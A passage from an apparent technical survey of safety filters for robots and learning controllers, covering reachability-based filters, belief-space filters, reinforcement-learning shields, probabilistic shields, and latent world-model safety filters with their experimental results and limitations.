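| AL-Sunni and colleagues, 26 runs each | Worst-case wind and drag | 100% | 0% reached the goal |
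| | No wind | 46% | 0% |
| | Best recent model | 100% | 100% |

The worst-case filter in the second simulation was safe only because it made the drone climb out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never return. The results for growing wind come from value functions computed on a grid. When Tonkens and colleagues used a neural network instead, violations rose from 2% to 34% of runs, largely because the network was inaccurate.

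AL-Sunni and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the filter retains at least one model that is no more optimistic than reality, and if some command satisfies all the conditions. Their list of candidate models covered winds almost five times as strong as the real one. If the list had not covered the real wind, choosing the best candidate would not have been enough, whereas Fisac and colleagues' filter could at least retreat.

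All these filters assume the drone's position is known, and in the experiments motion-capture cameras supplied it. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) applies the same reasoning to perception error. With a narrow allowance for errors in the estimated position, a simulated quadrotor collided in 1.55% of 2,000 flights. With a wider allowance it never collided, but when the filter first intervened, its unsafe region was on average 3.65 times as large as that of a filter that ignored such errors.

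### Learning what a person will do

For a robot among people, much of the disturbance comes from people's next actions. A filter that guards against every possible action can leave the robot almost no room to move. *Deception Game* (2023) introduced *belief-space filters*, which narrow the disturbance bound as the robot learns about the person. They compute V over the physical state and the robot's current beliefs together, so V accounts for what the robot is likely to learn in the next few seconds.

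*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) describes a car approaching someone who is crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 m/s in either direction, or a Segway rider, who may reach 8 m/s. As long as the car's estimated probability of a Segway is at least 20%, the filter must allow for 8 m/s. Below 20%, it allows for only 2 m/s.

In 1,000 simulated encounters with a person who tried to cause failures, the belief-space filter kept the car safe in 94.3%, and the car completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that considered only the physical state, the car stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%. The difference in safety may reflect how well each neural network learned to approximate its filter, because in theory a filter that guards against every action the person could take should be at least as safe as the belief-space filter.

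The guarantee again depends on the bound, because it holds only if the person's action is one that the car still considers possible. The simulated person learned to exploit this by moving in ways that kept the car uncertain. The car's inference failed in 475 of a further 20,000 trials, and 338 of those 475 ended in a safety failure. Only 100 of the other 19,525 trials did. The 2.4% of trials with inference errors therefore accounted for 77% of the safety failures.

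Hu trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether the inference would fail. If it predicts failure, the car does not use the filter and hands control to a driver or a more cautious backup. This raised the certified safety rate from 97.34% to 99.21%, but the classifier rejected about 5% of situations. Like Fisac and colleagues' check, the classifier restricts the filter to conditions in which the filter's model seems reliable, although Hu's basic version checks only at the start. The certified rate applies only to encounters with the simulated person used in the tests.

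### Thresholds that follow prediction errors

A learned value function can be wrong even if the wind is exactly as expected. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* describes a filter that adapts its threshold to such errors. Before each step, the network predicts how safe the task policy's command is. After the next observation, the filter computes an updated value and records how much the prediction exceeded it. It then raises the threshold by a margin large enough to cover a chosen share of past overestimates.

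If the target error rate is 20%, the margin initially covers 80% of the prediction errors. In the experiments, each error that exceeded the margin lowered the permitted error rate by 4 percentage points, which tends to widen the margin. Each step without such an error raised the rate by 1 point. The two adjustments balance when the error exceeds the margin in one step out of five. Unlike ordinary conformal calibration, this method works even if conditions change during the run.

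The guarantee concerns the long-run average error rate. If the permitted rate starts at 20%, the share of errors can be at most 21.7% after 1,000 steps, but it could still be 37% after 100. An error is a prediction that was too high by more than the margin, and it does not necessarily lead to a crash.

The researchers tested the filter on a simulated car that used camera images to navigate among obstacles, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. With a fixed threshold, the learned value was below zero in an average of 140 steps per run. With the adaptive threshold and a target of 10%, the average fell to 20. Both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached, from 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive one.

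These violations are also judged rather than objective, because the same network that guides the filter defines them. The threshold adapts only if the network's assessment changes after the next observation. If the network overestimates the car's safety both before and after it moves, the filter records no error and the margin does not grow.

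## Shields for reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. It has to try actions to learn their effects, which is why the drone in the previous section began by falling. A *shield* is a safety filter from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to prove that systems meet their specifications. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to learning controllers.

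### From a safety rule to allowed actions

Engineers write the safety rule in *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". G p means that p holds at every step, and X p means that p holds at the next step. In Alshiekh and colleagues' example of a water tank, G(level < 100) means that the tank never overflows. Another rule protects the inflow valve from wear:

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

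If the valve is open now and closed one second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. A similar rule applies to opening it.

Software translates the rules into an *automaton*, a set of states and transitions that stores just enough of the past to detect a violation. For the valve, the automaton counts the seconds since the last switch. The engineers also supply an *abstraction*, a coarse model that lists what could happen after each action. In the tank's abstraction, up to 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre per second flows out.

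The software combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game. The system picks actions, and the environment picks any outcome that the abstraction permits. The system loses if it ever breaks a rule. The *winning region* is the set of all states from which the system can avoid ever losing, whatever the environment picks, so it is the maximal safe set of the game. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region.

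The game for the tank has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres.

### A robot on a hot floor

Suppose a robot moves along a row of three squares with a wall at each end. Square 1 is cool, and squares 2 and 3 are hot. In each step the robot goes left, stays or goes right, and if it drives against a wall it stays where it is. It must never spend three steps in a row on hot squares:

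G ¬(hot ∧ X hot ∧ XX hot)

The automaton counts consecutive hot steps. Combining this count with the robot's position gives four states that the robot can reach from square 1 without breaking the rule. The table shows where each action leads.

| State | Left | Stay | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: square 1 | A | A | B |
| B: square 2, first hot step | A | C | D |
| C: square 2, second hot step | A | Rule broken | Rule broken |
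| D: square 3, second hot step | Rule broken | Rule broken | Rule broken |

To find the winning region, the software starts with all four states and repeatedly removes any state where no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. The first pass removes D, where the robot has not yet broken the rule but cannot avoid doing so. The second pass removes nothing, because the robot can go left from both B and C. The shield therefore allows every action in A, left or stay in B, and only left in C. A check that looked only one step ahead would also allow the robot to go right from B.

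Now suppose the wheels may slip, so that a robot trying to move may stay where it is. Going left from C might then break the rule, so the first pass removes C as well as D. Every action in B might lead to C or D, so the second pass removes B. Only A remains, and the shield never lets the robot onto the hot squares.

### When the abstraction is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible, but both proofs are relative to the abstraction. The robot can break the rule only after something happens that the abstraction excludes. The shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, but that environment may not be the real one.

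If the wheels do slip but the abstraction omits this, the shield lets the robot wait on square 2 for a second step, and one slip on the way out then breaks the rule. An unexpected event can make this worse, because the construction counts the game as won once the abstraction has proved wrong, and from then on the shield allows every action. If the robot tries to leave B but slips and ends up in C, the shield would even let it stay there. Fisac and colleagues' filter instead retreats when its model stops fitting.

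If the abstraction includes slipping but the floor is dry, the shield raises a false alarm every time the robot tries to enter square 2. If the engineers know that the wheels never slip twice in a row, they can make the abstraction more precise by adding this fact, and the shield will then let the robot enter square 2 as long as it turns back immediately.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

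A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of allowed actions to choose from. Like the filters in the previous sections, a *post-posed* shield lets the learner choose freely and replaces any action that is not allowed. It also works with a finished controller that has no information about the shield. A learner can submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first one it allows.

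After the shield replaces an unsafe action, the learner needs a reward for the action it originally chose. One option is a penalty, which discourages unsafe actions but does not guarantee that the learner will stop choosing them. The other is to give the unsafe action the same reward as its replacement. This does not discourage unsafe actions, because the shield always turns them into safe ones. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

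The learner may also need access to the shield's memory. B and C look identical to a robot that perceives only its square, but staying is allowed in only one of them.

### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In two of them, grid worlds of 9 × 9 and 15 × 9 squares, a robot had to visit coloured areas in order while avoiding walls. In the smaller grid it also had to avoid staying on a bomb for more than two steps, and in the larger one it had to avoid another moving robot. Computing the shields took two seconds or less. Only unshielded learners were penalised for breaking a rule, and shielded learners tended to learn faster, partly because each correction taught them about several actions at once.

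Another learner drove a car around a block. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn at most 7.5 degrees, so its minimum turning radius was about 23 pixels. The shield prevented every crash, although its only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

In the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, a shield made the learner surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing its performance. In the water tank experiment, shielded learners found the best policy much sooner than unshielded learners did.

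The abstractions of the grid worlds were exact, and the *Seaquest* shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator, although the learner received only the screen image. The experiments therefore did not test how well shields work when the abstraction is wrong or there are perception errors.

### Probabilistic shields

If the wheels slip one time in ten, a shield that guards against every possible slip still bars the robot from square 2. A *probabilistic shield* allows actions that carry a small risk. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows an action if the robot could then stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows only those nearly as safe as the safest one.

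A robot that turns back immediately after entering square 2 breaks the rule only if it slips twice, which has a probability of 1%. The risk is 10% if it waits for a step first and 91% if it goes right. With θ = 5%, the shield lets the robot enter and turn back immediately.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risk accumulates. After 100 visits, there is a 63% chance that the robot has broken the rule at least once. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that shields which judge each action separately do not guarantee any overall level of safety.

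They also prove that no shield can enforce an overall risk limit and still allow every policy that respects it. Suppose a robot is placed in one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action and a fatal one, and the overall risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms respects the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the robot is in one room, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done in the other. To enforce the limit, it therefore has to block the fatal action in at least one room, which also blocks the acceptable policy that takes the fatal action only there.

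A shield can enforce an overall risk limit by tracking how much of the permitted risk remains. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the remaining risk the *violation budget*. The budget starts at the permitted overall risk, and at each step the shield requires the expected remaining budget, counting a violation as 100%, to be no higher than the current one. With a budget of 5%, the robot on the hot floor could visit square 2 five times, at a combined risk of 4.9%, and would then have to avoid it.

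These calculations require knowing the probability of slipping. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls such knowledge a strong assumption, though most shielding methods make it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead use data to estimate a range for each probability, so that the ranges contain the true values with high confidence. Their shield uses the worst values in the ranges.

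If the data cannot rule out a slip probability of 20%, a visit might carry a risk of 4%, so the shield would allow only one visit. A shield that relied on an estimate of 10% when the truth was 20% would allow five visits, at an actual risk of 18%. In the team's experiments, shields based on single estimates sometimes violated the safety limit, while those based on ranges stayed within it. The learners earned more reward as more data narrowed the ranges.

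### What a filter costs a learner

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter can keep interrupting a learner without preventing it from finding the best policy. The paper compares two *Markov decision processes*, models in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.

In the *safety-critical process*, the goal is to earn as much as possible without ever failing:

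maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], subject to P(the robot never enters the failure set) = 1

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. No practical algorithm can solve this problem directly, so it serves as the benchmark.

In the *filtered process*, the learner can propose any action a in state s, but a filter φ replaces it with φ(s, a). The next state and the reward depend on φ(s, a), so for the learner the filter is part of the environment. An action is safe if all its possible outcomes lie in the maximal safe set. A *perfect* filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged.

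Let W(s) be the highest expected total reward from state s. In the filtered process it satisfies

W(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[W(s′)] }

where s′ is the next state. In the safety-critical process, it satisfies

W(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[W(s′)] }

A perfect filter can output every safe action and no others, so both maxima are taken over the same options. The equations are therefore equivalent and share a single solution, so the best policy in the filtered process, run with the filter, earns exactly as much as the best policy that never fails.

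The filtered process is also an ordinary decision process, so an algorithm that converges on such processes will converge here, provided its usual conditions hold, such as sufficient exploration. Alshiekh and colleagues had already used this argument to show that shielded learners converge. Oh and colleagues add the comparison with the best safe policy.

The result depends on the filter being permissive. Suppose the robot on the hot floor earns a reward for each part it fetches from square 2. The floor is dry, but the shield assumes that the wheels may slip. The learner still converges and never breaks the rule, but it never earns a reward. More training cannot help, because the shield blocks every action that leads to the parts. A false alarm doesn't reduce the learner's long-run reward if it blocks only actions that the best policy doesn't need.

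The theorem compares the learner with the best safe policy, and an unsafe policy might earn more reward. It does not cover how long training takes. It also assumes that the filter stays the same throughout training, so it does not apply to filters that re-estimate the safe set while the robot learns.

### Training with the filter switched on

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated two-wheeled robot. In one task, the robot had to circle quickly inside a square wall, and in the other it had to reach a goal without hitting four pillars or the wall. One filter used a learned value function, and the other simulated the fallback policy for up to 100 steps to check that the robot could stop.

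The simulating filter prevented every violation in five training runs per task. The value-based filter allowed some violations because its network was inexact, but fewer than occurred with either of two standard methods without a filter. Learners with filters earned at least as much reward as those without. In the circling task, the learner with the simulating filter earned much higher rewards and learned faster, probably because it spent less time on attempts that ended at the wall.

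Neither filter met the theorem's definition of perfect, so these results support the practical advice more than they test the proof. The violation count covers only the training of the task policy. It excludes the two million simulated steps the researchers first used to train the fallback policy, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 steps for each task.

A policy trained without a filter may perform worse once a filter is added. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared adding the filter after training with using it during training. A simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure of eight whose edges lay slightly outside the permitted area, and the highest possible score was 250. Policies trained with the filter received a penalty for each correction and started every run from a state that the filter could keep safe.

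| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, small penalty for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, larger penalty for corrections | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

Training with the filter improved the filtered score by 7% over plain training, but by only 2% over training with a well-chosen penalty for violations. The drone's commands also became smoother, because the policy no longer kept choosing actions that the filter had to correct. With a small penalty, however, the policy came to depend on the filter and could barely fly without it. A larger penalty prevented this, though all the policies still broke limits without the filter.

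On a real quadrotor, plain training scored 264 out of 375, training with a penalty for violations scored 312, and the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.

### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many robots learn from human demonstrations, which are usually recorded without a filter. A filter's corrections can therefore take these robots into unfamiliar situations. The optimality theorem does not cover this case, because the policy never trained in the filtered process.

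Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, propose a filter, PACS, that slows the robot down without changing its path. They use *diffusion policies*, which generate a short sequence of movements by gradually refining random noise. PACS plans a smooth path through the first few movements. Up to a thousand times per second, it checks whether the robot could continue briefly and then brake along this path without endangering anyone. If not, the robot follows the last braking motion that passed the check. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs still resemble its training data when the robot has slowed down.

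In one test, a robot arm sorted red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. The arm succeeded in 80% of 30 runs with PACS, 77% without a filter, and 43% with a control barrier function. The barrier function often pushed the arm into positions absent from the demonstrations, and the policy struggled to recover from them. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the average success rate was 69% with PACS and 4% with the barrier function.

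Without a filter, the arm broke the safety requirement in every sorting run. The requirement was that the arm stand still whenever a collision was possible, given how fast the person might move, so the arm could break it without hitting the person.

Braking works well if the obstacle eventually moves away, but a robot that brakes for a box permanently in its path will never finish its task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* instead uses a barrier function to steer the robot around obstacles, and changes the demonstrations. For each task, the researchers recorded 50 ordinary demonstrations and then 150 more of one of three kinds: further ordinary ones, varied ones that took curved or sideways paths with no obstacle present, or ones that avoided an obstacle on different sides.

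They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on a real arm with an obstacle in its path. Each entry in the table shows how often the robot completed the task without a collision in 20 runs.

| Model and task | Ordinary demonstrations, no filter | Ordinary, with filter | Varied, with filter | Obstacle-avoiding, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge into basket | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
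| π0.5, close a drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge into basket | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, close a drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The filter prevented all collisions but could make the task harder. With ordinary demonstrations and no filter, π0.5 closed the drawer in 45% of runs, though it hit the obstacle every time. With the filter, it closed the drawer in 5%.

The varied demonstrations helped even though they contained no obstacles to avoid, which suggests that the policy mainly needed experience completing the task from unusual positions. But the demonstrations could not replace the filter. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in the sponge task in 80% of runs when trained on varied demonstrations and 65% when trained on obstacle-avoiding ones. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

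## A robot arm that learns to recognise a coming spill

If a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, the sweets start to slide, and after a certain point no movement of the arm can keep them in. Engineers would struggle to write a filter for this by hand, because the cameras do not show where the sweets lie inside the bag and nobody has a practical formula for how the gripper, the soft bag and the sweets move together. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a *latent safety filter*, which learns to predict spills from camera images.

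Feldman and colleagues' warning system learned from people who stopped a robot when it seemed to be in danger. For the robot arm, a person only marks the images in which sweets have already spilled. The filter then computes which earlier states make a spill unavoidable, so it does not depend on a person judging when to step in.

### The parts of the filter

The filter makes predictions with a *world model* made of two networks. The *encoder* turns camera images and readings of the arm's position into a *latent* z, a list of numbers that summarises them. The *transition model* predicts the next latent from the current one and the arm's command. For the bag of sweets, the researchers used an existing image encoder, DINOv2, which divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. They left it unchanged and trained only the transition model, by comparing its predictions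 with the encoding of the next recorded image.

The training data came from 1,300 runs with the real arm. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 it picked up the bag without spilling anything, and in 150 it spilled sweets on the table. The spills were necessary because the filter can only guard against outcomes that its world model can predict.

The *failure classifier* ℓ assigns each latent a number, which should be positive if nothing has spilled and negative if something has. One of the researchers went through the runs and marked the frame at which each spill began, which took about two and a half hours. Training then minimises

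average of max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) over safe images + average of max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) over failure images

where δ is a positive constant. A safe image adds nothing to the sum once ℓ is at least δ, and a failure image adds nothing once ℓ is at most −δ. Without δ, the classifier could reach a perfect score by giving every image a zero. A new kind of failure requires new labels and further training, though *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that lets the user specify the failure with an image.

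The classifier takes the place of the margin g in the recursion for the safety value function:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over u of E[V(z′)] }

z′ is the next latent that the transition model predicts, and E averages over the possible outcomes when a world model predicts several. A latent contains far too many numbers for a grid, so another network learns V by trial and error inside the world model. Each practice run starts from a recorded image and continues with predicted latents, so it needs no more real spills. The same training produces the fallback policy, which picks the commands with the highest V.

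In each control cycle, the filter predicts the latent ẑ that the task policy's command would lead to. If V(ẑ) is greater than a threshold ε, the arm carries out that command; otherwise it carries out the fallback's. In theory ε could be zero, but the researchers set it to 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors and delays. For the robot at the wall, a threshold of 0.3 would mean 30 cm to spare. For the arm, ε has no physical unit, because V comes from a classifier whose output the researchers squeezed into the range −1 to 1. An engineer therefore has to find a suitable ε by testing.

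This rule switches all at once, which can disrupt the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a smoother version that doubled the task completion rate.

Each part of the filter can introduce one of the four kinds of error. A wrong classifier is a specification error, a wrong transition model is a model error, and an inexact V is an approximation error. The encoder can cause perception errors. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that the filter cannot distinguish two scenes that the encoder maps to the same latent. Nakamura and colleagues therefore offer no formal guarantee for the filter as a whole.

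### Checking the filter against the exact answer

Nobody can compute exactly when a bag of sweets is bound to spill, so Nakamura and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The car drives at 1 m/s and can turn at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of 0.8 m. If it is heading straight for the obstacle's centre, it has to start turning at least 1.02 m away, about half a metre before the edge. Only three numbers describe the car's state, two for position and one for heading, so a grid computation can determine which states are objectively safe.

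The latent filter received the car's heading and images of the scene, and learned from 2,000 random drives. For comparison, the researchers trained a second filter by the same method but gave it the car's exact position, the true equations of motion and the true failure set. The table shows the share of all states for which each filter's classification matched the grid computation.

| | Latent filter | Filter with exact information |
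|---|---|---|
| Safe, judged safe | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Unsafe, judged safe | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe, judged unsafe | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe, judged unsafe | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |

The *F1 score* combines both kinds of error into one number, which is 1 for a perfect filter. For the latent filter it is

2 × 75.9 / (2 × 75.9 + 0.3 + 2.1) = 0.984

This version measures how well the filter recognises safe states, which are the majority and are easy to recognise. The same formula applied to unsafe states gives 0.948. The two filters also erred in different directions. The latent filter passed about 1.4% of the unsafe states, while the filter with exact information passed 5%. Learning from images made the filter slightly more cautious, which in this case reduced the more dangerous kind of error.

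A correct verdict helps only if the fallback can then avoid the obstacle. The researchers started the car from 250 states in which a perfect controller would have kept it safe. The latent filter's fallback succeeded from 240 of these states, and the other filter's fallback succeeded from 246.

The conditions were favourable because the random drives covered a small area thoroughly and the simulator supplied the failure labels. To see what would happen with less complete data, the researchers trained another world model on drives in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid a collision.

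For example, suppose the car is on a straight path that would take it past the obstacle's centre with the centre 0.3 m to its left. It can still avoid the obstacle by turning right until it is 0.69 m short of drawing level with the centre. Turning left would take it across the front of the obstacle, so it would have to start that turn at least 1.2 m short. Between 1.2 m and 0.69 m, the car is objectively safe, but a filter that doesn't account for right turns will raise a false alarm.

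### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

In the next test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as neither fell over, so a filter that prevented contact would have made the task impossible. In one recorded run, V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they were lying down.

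The researchers ran the task from 50 starting positions. The task policy alone knocked over a red block in 36% of runs, although its training had included a penalty for doing so. With the filter, the rate fell to 20%, and the arm lifted the green block safely in all the other runs. This difference of eight runs suggests that the filter helps, but it isn't conclusive. An alternative filter, which estimated the risk of failure, reduced the rate to 28% with a lenient threshold. A stricter threshold reduced it to 22%, but the arm failed to finish the task in 70% of runs.

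For the test with real sweets, the researchers deliberately trained a task policy that causes spills when the bag is open. They trained it on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed from the inside so that nothing could fall out. They then recorded 15 runs with the filter and 15 without, counting only runs in which the arm grasped the bag.

Sweets spilled in 11 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, a reduction of 63.6%. If the filter made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in about 3% of such experiments. The spills were also smaller with the filter. Three of the four were a single sweet and the fourth was 24% of the bag's contents, whereas the arm often spilled about 85% without the filter.

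The same filter did not hinder a good policy, which had learned to lift the bag by the middle. That policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs, both with and without the filter. When a person controlled the arm remotely, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end, slowed side-to-side movements, and did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

The researchers had trained the filter only on red bags of Skittles. It also prevented spills from green and purple bags and on a black tablecloth, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. With one kind, the filter began to override the movement before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the old ones, while the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

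### Predicted recoveries that do not happen

The car's filter became too cautious when its training data lacked a way to escape, but a filter can also become too optimistic if the data lack failures. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated this with a car that had to stay out of a purple rectangle, using training data that contained no drives into it. When the world model predicted such a drive, the predicted car reached the rectangle and then jumped to a safe place elsewhere in the scene.

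Hansen and Wang (2026) call an output like this a *hallucination* in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, because it looks plausible but no longer corresponds to reality. Hallucinations are especially harmful in a safety filter. If the model fails to predict the crash, every margin on the predicted path can be positive, and so can V. The search for a fallback makes this worse because it selects the commands with the highest predicted V. A single falsely predicted escape is enough to make a state look safe when failure is unavoidable, and the fallback will attempt that escape.

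World models in general may even tend to predict recoveries. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used type of world model on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run. They compared 50-step predictions with the simulator's response to the same commands. Predictions that started from unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The five networks that predicted each next step disagreed at first but soon agreed about as closely as they did for familiar starts, even as the error in the predicted body positions grew. The researchers describe their evidence for the drift itself as qualitative, since it comes from plots of example predictions.

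### Treating uncertain predictions as unsafe

Seo and colleagues add uncertain predictions to the failure set. They train five or ten networks to predict the next latent, and each network gives a most likely value and a spread around it. The networks should make similar predictions where training data are plentiful, but will probably differ where data are missing.

The filter has to distinguish this kind of disagreement from ordinary randomness. If all the networks predict that a block may fall either way, the outcome is unpredictable but the model is not ignorant. The researchers therefore measure how much the combined prediction is more spread out than the individual ones. For two networks that predict a single number with the same scatter σ, and whose most likely values differ by Δ, their measure is

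u = −ln[ (1 + e^(−Δ²/4σ²)) / 2 ]

If the predictions are identical, u is 0, however large the scatter. If they differ by 1 and the scatter is also 1, u is 0.12. If they still differ by 1 but the scatter is 0.1, the networks make confident but conflicting predictions, and u is 0.69, almost exactly the maximum for two networks.

The filter then replaces the margin ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(c − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and c is the highest uncertainty allowed. A prediction with u above c now counts as a failure, just like a spill. Since the researchers recompute V with this margin, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not help entering unknown territory. V keeps the lowest margin, so one uncertain step marks the whole predicted path, even if the networks agree again later on. An error that builds up gradually may still escape notice.

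Conformal calibration sets the threshold c from held-out runs. In the simulations, there was a 95% chance that at least 95% of the predictions in a new run of the same kind would stay below c. This limits false alarms on familiar movements but does not guarantee that the filter will recognise an unfamiliar one.

The table compares this filter with the original latent filter.

| Test | Result | Original filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
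|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | Unsafe states judged safe | 30% | 5% |
| | Crashes from 181 difficult but safe starts | 37% | 18% |
| Pulling a block from a simulated stack | Failures | 30% | 20% |
| | Unfinished runs | 1% | 8% |
| Jenga with a real arm | Tower collapsed | 82% | 8% |

The car's training data consisted of 1,000 careful drives and only 50 random ones. When the researchers used 500 random drives, the two filters classified states equally accurately, so the extra caution mattered mainly where data were scarce. In the block task, the policy failed in 41% of runs without a filter. The uncertainty-aware filter overrode 38% of the policy's commands, compared with 7% for the original filter.

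In the Jenga test, the arm replayed 50 recorded sequences of commands that had made the tower collapse. This tests how well the filters prevent a collapse, but not whether the arm can finish its task afterwards. If the prediction is too uncertain even for the fallback's command, the robot stops and waits for help. The robot carried on when the target block had a different colour but stopped when the scene looked very different from the training images.

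### Adjusting caution to observed errors

When all the networks are wrong in the same way, as they were in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, their disagreement doesn't reveal the error. The adaptive-threshold filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* also failed on that drive, because its value estimates stayed consistent for several steps after the car sped up. They had all been learned from the same wrong model.

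Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent ẑ with the latent z that the encoder computes from the next camera images. The distance between the two is the prediction error. The filter uses the errors so far to compute a radius q that should cover about 80% of them, and widens or narrows q with the same adaptive rule as the filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. It then judges the next command by the lowest V within distance q of the new prediction.

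Suppose V(ẑ) is 0.5, the threshold is 0.15, and V falls by 0.3 for each unit of distance in the worst direction. With a radius of 0.5, the lowest value is 0.35, and the command passes. If a series of bad predictions increases the radius to 1.5, the lowest value is 0.05, and the fallback takes over. The researchers cap the radius at a limit set from familiar runs, because latents far from the prediction may not correspond to any possible scene. The filter starts each run at this limit, since it has not yet observed any errors.

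In one simulation, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The researchers disturbed the world model by delaying the images or changing the length of its time steps. Seo and colleagues' filter then had the fewest failures, but it classed so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. The arm completed the most runs with Cao and Bansal's filter, but it still left some unfinished, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an intervention.

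A real arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded successes and failures 480 times. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both filters that respond to unfamiliar or wrong predictions prevented many failures, while the original latent filter and the one with the adaptive threshold prevented few. When images were delayed, only Cao and Bansal's filter still did well. It took about 40 ms per step to run, slower than the others' 17 to 18 ms but within the 67 ms that the arm's control cycle allowed.

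Their guarantee is weaker than these results. With the simulation's settings, there is 95% confidence that the error stays within the radius in at least 53 steps of a 100-step run. The guarantee also assumes that the run resembles those used for calibration, which may no longer be true once the filter starts intervening.

The filter can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong. This works if the first errors are harmless, such as when a car begins to slide well before it reaches an obstacle. If the first wrong prediction is the one about the spill, the warning comes too late. Seo and colleagues' filter can avoid an unfamiliar movement before the robot tries it, but only if the networks disagree about what would happen.

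A latent filter can overestimate safety even when its world model is accurate, because V averages over possible outcomes. If a command leads to a V of 0.9 four times out of five and to −0.9 otherwise, the average is 0.54, and a filter with a threshold of 0.3 lets the command through. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) tested this with two simulated cars, one whose steering randomly reversed and one that random disturbances pushed off course. The averaging filter classified 13% of unsafe states as safe for the first car and 34% for the second.

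Their own filter reduced these figures to 5% and 7% by assuming the worst outcome that is still plausible according to the world model. For the second car, the share of safe states judged unsafe rose from 0 to 2%. On a real arm, failures fell from 44% to 13%. The limit on what counts as plausible must be calibrated, because the filter guards against impossible events if the limit is too wide and misses some possible ones if it is too narrow.

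## A filter whose learned representation omits an obstacle

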